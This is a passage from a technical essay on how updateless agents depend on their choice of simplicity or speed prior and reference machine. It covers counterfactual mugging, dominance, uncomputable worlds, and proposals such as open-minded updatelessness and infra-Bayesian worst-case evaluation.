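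For an updating predictor, it often makes little difference whether the penalty reflects evidence about the world or is only a convenience, because fast programs that fit the data usually predict well. An updateless agent, however, permanently gives slow worlds less priority because of the penalty. If its designers chose $S_{Kt}$ only because they could not compute $M$, an agent that refuses Omega because the heads world is slow is sacrificing that world to make a calculation easier. It would make more sense to use the speed prior to decide which programs to run first, and to weight their results by length alone. But then the agent would again be unable to tell how much the unfinished programs matter.

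### The speed of the reference machine

A speed prior still depends on the reference machine, and now the machine's speed matters as well as its language. The constant bound in the invariance theorem does not carry over to Kt. If a new machine needs $c$ extra bits to imitate the old one and takes $t^d$ steps to carry out $t$ of the old steps, a program of length $\ell$ can cost as much as

$$\ell + c + d\log_2 t$$

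on the new machine, so the difference grows with the running time.

*The New AI* uses machines with several work tapes because a machine with only one can be quadratically slower, which corresponds to $d = 2$. If both programs from the first example were slowed by the full amount, A's total would be 140 bits and B's 210 bits, and A's advantage would grow from $2^{30}$ to $2^{70}$. The same change can reverse the best policy in the mugging. If heads takes 11 times as long as tails on the faster machine, paying is worth about 742 dollars. On the slower machine, heads could take 121 times as long as tails, and paying would then lose about 17 dollars.

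Time can also be measured in ways other than counting steps on a Turing machine. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) describes a family of speed priors, which can penalise average or maximum running time on a Turing machine, or the size or depth of an electronic circuit. Size is the number of components in the circuit, and depth is the number on the longest path a signal takes through it. A circuit that simulates billions of regions developing side by side can be shallow but needs an enormous number of components. Penalising depth instead of size therefore removes most of the penalty on large worlds. A quantum reference machine would similarly remove most of the penalty on quantum worlds.

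For prediction, these choices matter much less. Schmidhuber argues that a predictor based on $S_{Fast}$ still does well if the data come from a less efficient program or a different computer. Filan and colleagues assume that universal machines can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the choice of machine changes only the constants in their logarithmic bounds.

Under a prior that penalises running time, the best policy can depend on the machine used to define the prior. A designer can build a machine that carries out 128 ordinary steps of the tails program in a single step and runs everything else at normal speed. If the heads and tails programs have the same length and would otherwise take the same time to run, this change makes refusing Omega the best policy, without changing either program's length.

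## What could justify weighting worlds by simplicity

Under a universal prior or a speed prior, the designer's choice of machine can determine which policy is best, so the designer needs a reason to trust the weights. The usual reason comes from prediction, where the weights soon stop mattering. Some defenders instead derive the prior from axioms of rational choice, and others treat the weights as how much the agent cares about each world.

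### Dominance

If an algorithm can approximate a prior $\nu$ from below, then $\nu$ has some positive weight $w$ in the universal prior $M$, which is a mixture of all such priors. The other terms in the mixture are never negative, so $M(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$ for every string $x$. This property is called dominance. As with a change of reference machine, using $M$ instead of $\nu$ adds at most a fixed amount to a predictor's total logarithmic loss. If $w$ is $2^{-10}$, the total loss is at most ten bits higher, whatever produces the sequence.

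For policies, the same property guarantees much less. Suppose the agent ought to use $\nu$ but uses the whole mixture, in which $\nu$ has weight $w$ and everything else has weight $1-w$. Let values lie between 0 and 1, and let $\pi$ be the best policy under the mixture. Whatever $\pi$ loses under $\nu$, compared with the best policy for $\nu$, it must make up under the rest of the mixture, where it can gain at most 1. Therefore

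$$w\,(V^*_\nu - V^\pi_\nu) \le 1-w, \quad\text{so}\quad V^*_\nu - V^\pi_\nu \le \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

With $w = 0.9$, the agent loses at most 0.11. With $w = 1/2$ or less, the bound is at least 1, so it permits the agent to lose everything, and the dogmatic prior shows that a loss this large can occur. A weight of $2^{-10}$ is therefore enough for a predictor but guarantees nothing to an agent that chooses a policy. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls Solomonoff's method a universal solution to "passive" prediction problems, in which the predictor does not influence the data.

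Sterkenburg doubts that dominance justifies calling $M$ "universal", even for prediction. *Solomonoff induction* distinguishes two claims. The first is that the predictor succeeds whenever a computable process generates the data. The second is that it does about as well as any computable predictor, whatever generates the data. The second claim resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. However, the predictor based on $M$ is not computable, so it is outside the class of methods it is compared with. Widening the class to include it does not help, because the same diagonal argument then applies to the wider class. If we settle for the first claim, a plain mixture of all computable probability measures satisfies it too, and that mixture never loses probability.

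Sterkenburg also argues that simplicity contributes nothing to the guarantee, because dominance requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Suppose we fill the machine's input tape by flipping a biased coin that lands 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten ones then has weight of about 0.35, while a program of ten zeros, though equally long, has a weight of one in ten billion. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as a fair one. In Sterkenburg's view, the only practical advice left in the theory is to include as many hypotheses as possible. An updateless agent needs more than that, since its choices can depend on how much weight each hypothesis gets.

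### Deriving the prior from axioms

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, try to derive the prior from four principles for an agent's behaviour: the agent expresses its guesses as programs, accepts and rejects bets consistently, bases its initial choices only on program length and the stakes, and keeps its guess after an observation that agrees with it.

Consistency about bets gives the agent weights. A bet pays some amount, perhaps negative, in each possible world. Sunehag and Hutter require that the agent be willing to take one side or the other of any bet, that sums and multiples of acceptable bets be acceptable, and that the agent accept a bet that cannot lose and never reject one that is certain to win. They prove that there are then nonnegative weights $p_j$ such that the agent accepts a bet with payoffs $r_j$ if

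$$\sum_j p_j r_j > 0,$$

and rejects it if the sum is negative. The proof assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero for worlds far down the list. Without this assumption, the agent's preferences may not reduce to a weight for each world unless one adds another axiom.

Extending this to policies gives ex ante value. If policy $i$ earns a total reward of $R_{ij}$ in world $j$, the agent picks the policy with the highest $\sum_j p_j R_{ij}$. Sunehag and Hutter have in mind environments that react only to actions, but the theorem about bets needs only a table of payoffs, which a world that reacts to the whole policy also provides. The axioms therefore support an updateless agent's use of weights, but they do not determine which weights are right, and they allow some worlds to have zero weight.

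The weights come from the third principle, which Sunehag and Hutter call indifference. They illustrate it with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If a code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code has one letter for each object, each gets 1/3. A bet that wins 3 dollars on a carrot and loses 2 dollars otherwise has an expected gain of 50 cents under the first code and an expected loss of about 33 cents under the second. Sunehag and Hutter answer that a universal machine's weights are at least a constant fraction of those from any other computable code, but this is dominance again and leaves the choice between policies open.

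Their last principle yields ordinary conditioning because, in prediction, a sequence that the data have ruled out no longer affects the reward. In the counterfactual mugging, such a sequence still affects the reward, so conditioning departs from the agent's original plan.

### Uncomputable worlds

A universal prior includes only hypotheses that an algorithm can at least approximate. Dai has long objected to this restriction. In one of his examples, discussed in Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), aliens who have proved honest and benevolent say they own a halting oracle. A prior over computable worlds gives their claim a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

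*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai 2009) argues that no prior can be wide enough, even if it is widened to include such worlds. The argument adapts the paradox of "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than twelve words", which itself defines that integer in fewer than twelve words. Take any prior $P$, and let $x_n$ be the first object in alphabetical order whose probability under $P$ is below one in $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n$. This function of $n$ grows extremely fast. It is 3 for $n=1$, about 7.6 trillion for $n=2$, and a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes for $n=3$. Since $x_n$ has a short description, a truly universal prior should not make it so improbable.

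Abram Demski asked whether the argument needs the assumption that description length alone determines probability. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance. In it, a second prior $P'$ gives each $x_n$ probability $3^{-n}$ and rescales $P$ for everything else. At $n=2$, $P'$ assigns 1/9 where $P$ assigns less than one in 7.6 trillion, and the ratio grows without limit, so $P$ does not dominate $P'$ by any constant factor. Defining $P'$ takes a slightly stronger mathematical language than defining $P$. The result does not contradict the theorem about $M$, because no algorithm can approximate the corresponding $P'$ from below. But it means there is always a wider prior, so a designer has to choose where to stop as well as which machine to use.

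Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the universal prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. A person who reasons about halting oracles is still reasoning computably, so the mixture already contains that person's predictions. Dai accepted this guarantee only against competing predictors that must state their probabilities as numbers they can compute, and denied that it extends to decisions. His first counterexample used an adversary with unlimited computing power, and Yudkowsky asked for a more natural one.

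Dai's next example uses the busy beaver numbers. $BB(n)$ is the largest finite output, on a standard measure, of any Turing machine with $n$ states that halts, and no algorithm computes it for every $n$. The sequence in the example consists of runs of ones, with lengths $BB(1)$, $BB(2)$, $BB(4)$ and so on, separated by zeros. In each round, a player can bet on 1 and receive $2^{-100}$ regardless, or bet on 0 and receive 1 if a zero comes up. Once the runs are long enough, always betting on 1 is the best computable strategy. But an agent that uses the universal prior bets on 0 whenever it gives a zero a probability above $2^{-100}$. It does this in rounds that are easy to describe, such as the one where a zero would make the current run exactly twice as long as the previous one. These bets fail, because the next busy beaver number has no such short description. Each failed bet loses only $2^{-100}$,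 but every run adds more of them, so the total loss has no limit.

One critic answered that the human player knows from the start that the sequence comes from busy beaver numbers, while the agent must learn everything from its observations. Dai replied that, on the usual argument for the universal prior, an agent using it should match every computable rival, including those with special knowledge. This seems right, since the bound on logarithmic loss also covers those rivals. The critic also objected that tailoring an agent to busy beaver numbers would harm it in similar-looking worlds.

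Dai traces the failure to how agents write down their beliefs. Someone who thinks the next symbol is 0 with probability $1/BB(100)$, and would win $BB(101)$ for a correct guess, can tell that the bet is good without computing either number. If we allow such beliefs, Dai argues, the universal prior is not guaranteed to be the best even for prediction. Yudkowsky later granted that reasoning with symbols might improve decisions in an uncomputable world, though not predictions of experience.

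Both examples need unlimited stakes, either endless undiscounted bets or an unbounded payoff. For an agent with bounded utility and ordinary discounting, uncomputable worlds cause less trouble, because computable ones can imitate them for a while. Suppose the aliens' oracle reports which of the first million programs on a list will halt. A program that stores only the number that halt, which takes about 20 bits, can run them all until that many have stopped and then give every answer correctly. This may take an extremely long time, but the universal prior does not penalise running time.

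An updating predictor therefore loses only about 20 bits by leaving the real oracle out of its prior. An updateless agent might lose more. If the heads world in the mugging contained such an oracle and the tails world did not, 20 extra bits would far exceed the 6.6 bits needed to make refusing the better policy. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't remove this difficulty, because even though the person's reasoning is in the mixture, good predictions cannot raise its influence on how the agent compares those two worlds.

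### Weights as a measure of concern

Perhaps the weights are not beliefs. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* sets out four readings of them.

| What exists | What the weights express | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Beliefs about which world is real | Nothing is known about how that world came to be the real one |
| All possible worlds | Beliefs about which world one is in | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights cannot all be equal |
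| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary |
| All possible worlds | How much one cares about each world | The weights seem arbitrary, but values may be allowed to be |

A prior that represents total ignorance should contain no information, but anyone could work out from a universal prior which machine defined it. One could reply that evolution has built useful information into our expectations, but Dai answers that evolution then resembles updating, which needs a prior of its own. He leans towards the last reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem for it, although it adds another hard question to the problem of what we value.

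Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, had earlier considered a bet across two universes with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bet wins 10 dollars in the first and loses 10 in the second, so its expected value is 8. An agent that gave the universes equal probability, but valued a dollar at 1.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, would also value the bet at 8. An updateless agent's choices depend only on the product of weight and utility, so they cannot show which description is correct.

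Scott Garrabrant defends a strong form of this view. He thinks that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally, and he cares more about the simple ones. He prepares for the sun to rise because his actions matter most to him in the worlds where it does. He answers the charge that this discriminates against people with complicated laws of physics by saying that it treats every input tape equally. A world whose program is 20 bits shorter is produced by about a million times as many tapes. But which world a tape produces depends on the machine that reads it, so a weighting that treats tapes equally on one machine can treat them unequally on another.

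If weights are values, a person could care only about worlds where their wishes come true. Dai replies that people don't in fact have such values. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would not put all their money into lottery tickets. On this view, rationality doesn't tell people which worlds to care about, just as it doesn't tell them what to enjoy.

Dai's reply implies that the simplicity prior should be judged by how well it matches what people actually value. Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, doubts that it matches. Suppose everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally. A world with this one disorderly event needs a longer program than the same world without it. If the event takes 1,000 extra bits to specify, a simplicity prior reduces the world's importance by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Benya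 cares less about such a world, but not nearly that much less.

In a comment on Benya's essay, Dai applies the dominance argument to values. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so the way a person distributes concern over worlds cannot differ too much from a universal prior. An agent with that prior may therefore look fairly reasonable to us while having what Dai calls "the wrong values from our perspective". A constant factor is even less reassuring for values than for beliefs, because no observation will show the agent that its values are wrong. If the factor is $2^{100}$, the agent can neglect almost everything a person cares about.

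On this reading, the choice of reference machine depends on what the agent cares about. Kosoy thinks that no version of the Solomonoff measure is the standard one, and that choosing one is as arbitrary and agent-dependent as choosing a utility function. An agent with a dogmatic prior then makes no mistake. It cares almost entirely about worlds that punish departures from its policy, so it does well by its own standard, although nobody would want to build it. Designers have a reason to reject its machine, since they do not share its concerns, but this gives people with other concerns no reason to accept the machine the designers prefer.

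A commenter on Benya's post describes the consequence for science. Suppose two groups with different simplicity priors expect different results from a large particle collider. After the experiment, the group whose expectation failed can say that it lives in one of the more complicated worlds, which it cares about less, and that it never predicted otherwise. Their apparently factual dispute becomes an ethical one that no experiment can settle. The two groups could still bet as people who disagree about facts would, each giving up money in the worlds it cares about less, but losing would give neither a reason to change its weights.

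The same commenter objects that this defense could also support absurd beliefs. In a universe so large that everything possible happens somewhere, a person could defend belief in a teapot between Mars and Jupiter by caring mainly about copies of themselves whose solar systems contain one. Garrabrant concedes that there is no objective difference between the two cases, but replies that simple worlds really are more important from his point of view, just as killing really is wrong from his point of view.

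Matolcsi wants a reason to reject a friend's claim that there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. But some universal machine has Bigfoot built into its language, and on that machine the estimate is reasonable. Matolcsi concludes that no formal prior can define probability, and prefers to ask which bets a person would make in terms of what they ultimately value. For example, a person could be asked whether they would rather have a happy planet appear far away if there is hyperinflation or if a random draw with a 10 per cent chance succeeds. This works for everyday questions but breaks down for stranger ones, such as whether we live in a simulation, because it then matters whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

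### Whether the other worlds exist

Some people treat the weights as matters of fact by supposing that simpler worlds are more real. They start from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* notes that nobody can draw at random from an infinite set with equal chances, and favours weighting the draw by simplicity, so that simpler universes "exist more". But the impossibility of equal chances shows only that the weights must be unequal, not that they should depend on program length or which machine should be used to measure it.

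The hypothesis itself is disputed. Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, accepts that the physical world has the same form as some mathematical structure, but notes that Tegmark goes further and says the world *is* that structure. Wyeth, who rejects choosing policies for all mathematically possible worlds, suspects that believers mistake a feature of their own models for a feature of reality. In their correspondence, Wyeth and Dai reduce their disagreement to a few points.

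Dai argues that a world which runs every possible program has a very short description, since a collection can be simpler than its members. The hypothesis that we live in such a world is consistent, no observation seems able to refute it, and it would explain why the constants of physics permit life. An agent should therefore give it some weight when deciding what to do. Wyeth finds the first step circular, because running every program is simple only if one already measures simplicity by programs. The hypothesis also needs extra bits to say where in the collection we are, which roughly cancel the bits saved by the short description. As for the constants, physicists adjust their theories to fit a universe already known to contain life, and nobody has shown that other constants would rule life out. We also don't know that our universe is computable, since the computable theories we have are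 incomplete or wrong.

Dai replies that the point about collections holds for any measure of simplicity that does not penalise size, not just those based on Turing machines, and that our own universe looks too wasteful to have come from a measure that does. This answers the charge of circularity well, but it does not address the added complexity of specifying our location. Wyeth concedes that we should take the larger collection seriously if our universe is a typical simple program. Wyeth puts the chance of something like this at about a third, but expects that a better-informed reasoner could rule it out.

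Even a modest probability that all computable worlds exist can be enough for an updateless agent to act on. Suppose Omega asks for 100 dollars in our world, and the world where Omega would pay 10,000 exists only if all computable worlds do. If the two worlds have equal weight and $p$ is the probability that all computable worlds exist, paying is the better policy when $10{,}000\,p > 100$, or $p > 0.01$. At Wyeth's figure of a third, the agent should pay. But if the other world's program is seven bits longer, its weight is 128 times smaller and the condition becomes $p > 1.28$, so the agent should refuse even if it is certain that the other world exists.

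## Ways to reduce dependence on the starting prior

None of the arguments for simplicity priors singles out one reference machine, so several researchers have tried to make an updateless agent's choices depend less on the machine it starts with. Their proposals let the agent observe before it commits, let it revise its prior, or have it choose policies that do acceptably well under many priors.

### A machine that only observes

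Kosoy's updateless intelligence metric could give its highest score to a program of all zeros if the prior favoured the Snark universe. To fix this, Kosoy split the agent's hardware into two machines, a "child" and an "adult". The child receives the same inputs as the adult and can read the adult's outputs, but it has no outputs of its own and can only write a program into a special memory. When a human operator ends the childhood, the hardware copies this program into the adult machine, which then acts on the world.

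The revised metric scores programs for the child. The original formula estimated utility on the assumption that the idealised machine runs the code $q$. The new formula assumes only that

$$Q(X(T)) = Q^*(X(T);\,q),$$

where the left side is what the special memory contains at the end of childhood, and the right side is what $q$ would have written there from the inputs that the child receives. The condition leaves open which code the child is actually running, so Snarks that inspect the child's code cannot affect the score.

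Snarks can still inspect the adult, but the child may detect them before it writes the adult's program. In the earlier example, the all-zeros code scored highest whenever the Snark universe had a weight above 1/6. A child that can tell the universes apart writes all zeros in the Snark universe and a more useful program elsewhere, which is the best choice at any weight. If the universes look alike until childhood ends, the child has to write the same program in both, and the 1/6 threshold applies again. Kosoy suggests running a demonstration program on the adult during childhood, so that the child sees what its outputs do.

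Kosoy hoped that such an agent would find the right model of its universe whatever Solomonoff prior it started with, but did not prove that the choice of machine has only a weak effect. A proof would need further assumptions, because the metric still ranks the child's programs by their average score under the prior. A prior that gives nearly all its weight to universes where observation is useless can favour a child that ignores what it sees. Kosoy also noticed that an agent with limited computing power has a similar bias in its beliefs about mathematics, and proposed an even earlier "fetus" stage, with no external inputs, for learning mathematics.

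### Committing from a later standpoint

Wyeth proposes instead that the agent choose commitments by evidential decision theory, using everything it now knows. The agent can then ignore worlds that contradict the basic facts about its universe, but it gives up some deals with those worlds. In a counterfactual mugging, it pays Omega if it thought of the scenario before the coin toss, but refuses if it first hears of the scenario after seeing tails.

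Wyeth concedes that this protects the agent only if it does not rewrite itself as soon as it is created. The agent might need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and could learn about the world in the meantime, but this is not guaranteed. Wyeth adds that letting a new agent rewrite itself is dangerous under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes.

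Demski's condition of "eventual learning" requires the agent to keep updating the prior it uses to choose its policy. Let $P_t$ be the agent's beliefs after it has updated on everything up to time $t$. At time $t$, the agent chooses its policy as an updateless agent with the prior $P_{f(t)}$ would, where $f(t)$ may lag far behind $t$ but must grow without limit. This resembles Demski's earlier method of policy selection.

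Suppose Omega tosses a coin in week 10 and returns every week, and $f(t) = t/2$. The agent pays from week 10 to week 19, while its standpoint is still before the toss, and then stops. If the coin landed tails, the agent has lost 1,000 dollars. With $f(t) = \sqrt{t}$, it pays until week 99 and loses 9,000. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying under either rule, because its standpoint is always before the latest toss. The agent therefore stops giving up money for any one unreal world but still benefits from new deals. However, before the first toss it would prefer to bind itself to pay forever, since each extra week is worth 4,950 dollars in expectation, so an agent that follows the condition loses the consistency that motivated updateless choice.

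Demski's second condition, "learning-UDT", is meant to keep that consistency by restricting the prior. It requires that for every $n$ there be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to $P_n$. This includes the original prior $P_0$, so the same actions must eventually be best under both early and late beliefs. The repeated mugging with a single coin violates this, because paying forever is best according to $P_0$ and refusing is best according to later beliefs. Demski compares this restriction to the common assumption in learning theory that an environment has no traps. It is an open problem whether any prior broad enough to be useful satisfies the condition.

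### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility its prior left out, it should work out what prior it ought to have had at the start. It should then follow the policy that was best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. Unlike conditioning, this does not lower the weight of a possibility merely because the agent's observations contradict it.

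Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice gets $-1$ if she swerves and her opponent keeps going, and $-10$ if they crash. Her opponent predicts her policy perfectly, so if she would never swerve, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. At first, she doesn't consider that her opponent might be a "crazy" driver who never swerves. Once she does, never swerving is worth $-10p$, where $p$ is the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy driver. If $p$ is above 1/10, she switches to swerving.

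A normal opponent can exploit this by not swerving, which makes Alice think of the crazy driver and swerve. She then gets $-1$ from an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. With $p = 1/2$, that version has an expected value of $-5$ by Alice's revised prior, while swerving has $-1$. They show that no version can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer the one that is best by that prior.

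An exact universal prior already includes every computable world, so an agent that uses one can become newly aware only of uncomputable possibilities. Open-mindedness matters more to an agent that approximates the prior and discovers programs late. It could also help an agent that comes to doubt its reference machine, if the agent may revise its prior after finding better principles for choosing one. Macé and colleagues want to allow this but leave it to future work, and they are unsure whether such principles exist. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule in the philosophical literature, would not help because it keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities fixed. An agent that followed it could add new worlds but could not correct a reference machine's bias between two worlds it already knew.

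*Geometric UDT* models open-mindedness as a bargain between hypotheses. The fallback is an updating agent's policy, and no hypothesis may end up worse off than under that policy. Choosing the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains amounts to replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one. But if two hypotheses have exactly opposite utility functions, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so neither can gain and the product is always zero. One such pair can block an agreement that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski acknowledges that a very broad set of hypotheses might contain the opposite of every member, in which case no departure from the fallback is possible.

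### Why no revision is safe in general

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that these proposals cannot avoid a trade-off. Letting an action depend on a piece of information helps the agent respond to its situation but also lets others influence the agent through that information, as Alice's opponent does. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because either that decision depends on the information, and others can exploit the dependence, or the agent has made it from its prior, like any other updateless agent.

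A predictor might punish agents for revising their prior, just as another might punish them for updating on a coin flip. Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes agents for revising their prior, provided that the resulting theory behaves reasonably when the assumption fails. He also points out that an agent facing many similar offers can accept some and refuse others. Soto replies that the agent still cannot get the benefits of both accepting and refusing in any single decision.

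In the discussion of Soto's essay, a defender of open-mindedness answers that an agent can take into account any specific reason it knows why revising would be harmful, and that if it knows of none, expecting harm would be arbitrary. This is a good answer for an agent whose current judgement is sound, but an agent with a dogmatic prior might think it has such a reason in every case. Soto's argument shows that no rule for revision works for every prior. Some rules could still work well for particular priors and environments, and Soto thinks research should look for them.

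### Physics and logic

Kosoy later proposed that an agent should keep its prior about the physical world but learn about mathematics. Kosoy gives up on learning the physical universe in general because it may contain traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the best outcome forever and any other move leads to the worst. In the other, the results are reversed. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that makes the move with probability $p$ falls short of the best outcome by $1-p$ in the first environment and by $p$ in the second, and one of these is always at least 1/2. The agent learns which environment it is in only after the first move has fixed the outcome, so only a prior can give the agent a reason to choose one first move over another.

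An agent can run unlimited mathematical experiments as long as running a computation has no harmful side effects. Kosoy's later design again separates learning from acting. A learner runs computations on a simulator, without any outside observations, and writes a program for a controller, which then interacts with the world. These computations serve as thought experiments about possible plans. With enough computing power, the learner should come close to the best plan under the fixed physical prior. To make this possible, the design ignores the side effects of the learner's own computations. Kosoy admits that this departs from strict updatelessness, but argues that it is fair to judge an agent by its decisions and not by how it reaches them.

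This division addresses Wyeth's worry about early mathematical mistakes. Kosoy expects such an agent to stop paying if Omega keeps using the same digit of pi, but to keep paying if Omega uses a new digit each time. The exact conditions under which its behaviour approaches that of an updateless agent are still unknown.

A commenter on Soto's essay similarly suggested that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Soto objected that no sharp line separates the two, and that other agents might exploit one that learns from its calculations. The first objection is weak if designers specify both the agent's input channel and its internal calculations. The second still holds, because Alice's opponent in Chicken benefits if she calculates that the opponent will keep going and swerves as a result. The commenter was willing to accept some such losses for the sake of clear thinking.

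### Judging policies by their worst prior

The remaining approach does not rely on a single prior. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and described on the podcast AXRP in 2021, represents a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions and evaluates each policy by its expected value under the worst of them. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, it might require every second bit of a sequence to be zero and allow the other bits to be anything, even uncomputable.

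*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an example in which one knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 100 if the ball is red is then worth 30, and a bet that pays 100 if it is not red is worth 40. An ordinary Bayesian's values for the two bets would add up to 100.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* distinguishes mixtures that average hypotheses by weight from mixtures that take the worst of them. Applied to reference machines $U_1, \ldots, U_n$, the second kind gives the rule

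$$\max_\pi\; \min_i\; V_{U_i}^\pi,$$

where $V_{U_i}^\pi$ is the ex ante value of policy $\pi$ on machine $U_i$. Averaging over the machines would only produce another universal prior, as Young showed.

Suppose one machine gives Omega's world a weight of 0.9 and No-mega's world 0.1, and another machine reverses these weights. Paying is worth 4,455 dollars on the first machine and 495 on the second, while refusing is worth 1,000 and 9,000. If the agent can't randomise, refusing has the better worst case. If it can, and each predictor's reward is proportional to the probability of the response it rewards, paying with a probability of about 0.67 guarantees an expected 3,311 dollars on either machine. Choosing the policy with the best worst case means the designer doesn't have to choose weights for the two machines.

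The designer still has to choose the set of machines. If the set includes every universal machine, some rigged machine can bring any policy's value close to zero. All policies then have practically the same worst case, so the rule cannot distinguish between them. Leaving out unnatural machines would bring back the problem of saying which machines are natural.

Worst-case evaluation can also make an agent too cautious. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict what follows one recommended action in each state and place no limits on what follows the others. Under worst-case evaluation, an action with no predicted outcome looks as bad as one predicted to earn nothing.

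The closest work on universal priors is by Wyeth and Hutter. They derive their set of distributions from the probability mass a semimeasure loses, so the whole set depends on a single machine.

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent treats the prediction as unknown and assigns infinite utility to any outcome that proves it wrong. Such an outcome can never be the worst case, so the worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The method works only if a false prediction has some chance of being exposed. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only for agents that would leave the $1,000 behind when they see it full. The predictor can then wrongly leave that box empty, and the error is never exposed because the agent never faces a full box.

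Updating each distribution in the set separately can make the agent abandon its original plan, and Kosoy gives the counterfactual mugging as an example. To prevent this, the agent attaches two numbers to each distribution. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the probability of what the agent has observed, and the offset $b$ is what its policy earns in the cases it has ruled out, weighted by their probability. With a fair coin, an agent that has seen tails and follows the paying policy has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $b = 5{,}000$. Paying is then worth $0.5 \times (-100) + 5{,}000 = 4{,}950$ dollars, the same as before the toss. The rule preserves the original plan even if the prior behind it was bad.

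### The two-program mugging

The proposals differ most clearly when the heads and tails worlds have separate programs and the heads program is seven bits longer. Paying then has an ex ante expected value of $-22$ dollars, so an ordinary updateless agent refuses. The table applies when nothing the agent saw before the toss favours either program.

| Proposal | Choice after tails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
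| Child and adult machines | Refuses | The child's score still uses the prior weights of both worlds |
| Later standpoint or eventual learning | Refuses | The weights are unchanged before the toss, and heads has no weight after it |
| *Geometric UDT* | Refuses | The tails hypothesis would lose 100 dollars and get nothing back |
| Open-mindedness about the prior | Pays if it cuts the gap to six bits or fewer | It chooses again as if before the toss |
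| Fixed physics, learned logic | Refuses | The gap belongs to the prior about physics |
| Worst case over machines | Refuses if any machine in the set has a gap of seven bits or more | That machine makes paying a loss |

Evidence from before the toss would help some of these agents. If the heads program had predicted the earlier observations 1.3 times as well as the tails program, an agent that committed just before the toss would pay. An ordinary updateless agent would also pay, provided that Omega considers what it would do after the same observations. The later standpoint's advantage is that it removes worlds that don't fit those observations at all, such as Lizard World.

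*Geometric UDT* refuses even if the two programs are equally long, because it treats them as separate parties to the bargain. If one program tosses the coin, both outcomes belong to the same hypothesis, which gains 4,950 dollars from paying. In an earlier sketch, Demski used a different fallback, in which both sides end up with nothing. There the agent starts with 500 dollars and Omega makes the offer five times. If the agent pays $k$ times, the product of its final wealth in the two worlds is

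$$(500 - 100k)(500 + 10{,}000k),$$

which is highest at $k = 2$. The prior weights do not appear in this product, so the agent pays twice on every reference machine. The result depends instead on how much money it starts with and on the choice of fallback.

Among the proposals in the table, only open-mindedness can remove the seven-bit gap itself. An agent might conclude that the gap was an accident of its programming language and that the two worlds should have had equal weight. The change gains 4,950 dollars under the agent's new prior but loses 22 dollars under its old one, so the agent needs some reason to trust its new judgement over the old. Soto objects that nothing guarantees it will have one.

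The infra-Bayesian treatment of predictors fails here for a different reason. When a single hypothesis includes the coin toss, tails has positive probability and can expose a false prediction. But if the heads world is a separate hypothesis, tails never occurs in it, so Omega can predict refusal without ever being proved wrong. In the worst case, Omega then pays nothing on heads whatever the agent would do, and the agent refuses even if the heads and tails worlds have equal weight. To avoid this, the heads program has to call the agent's policy directly, as Dai's world programs do.

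The agent does pay under a different worst-case rule, which chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for a given machine. Suppose the set contains one machine with no gap and one with a gap of seven bits. The largest regret from refusing is 4,950 dollars, on the first machine, and the largest from paying is only 22 dollars, on the second, so the agent pays. However large a machine's gap is, it can't raise the regret of paying above the 100 dollars that Omega asks for. But if the set also includes a machine that gives substantial weight to Lizard World, where refusing earns a million dollars, paying has the larger maximum regret and the agent refuses again.
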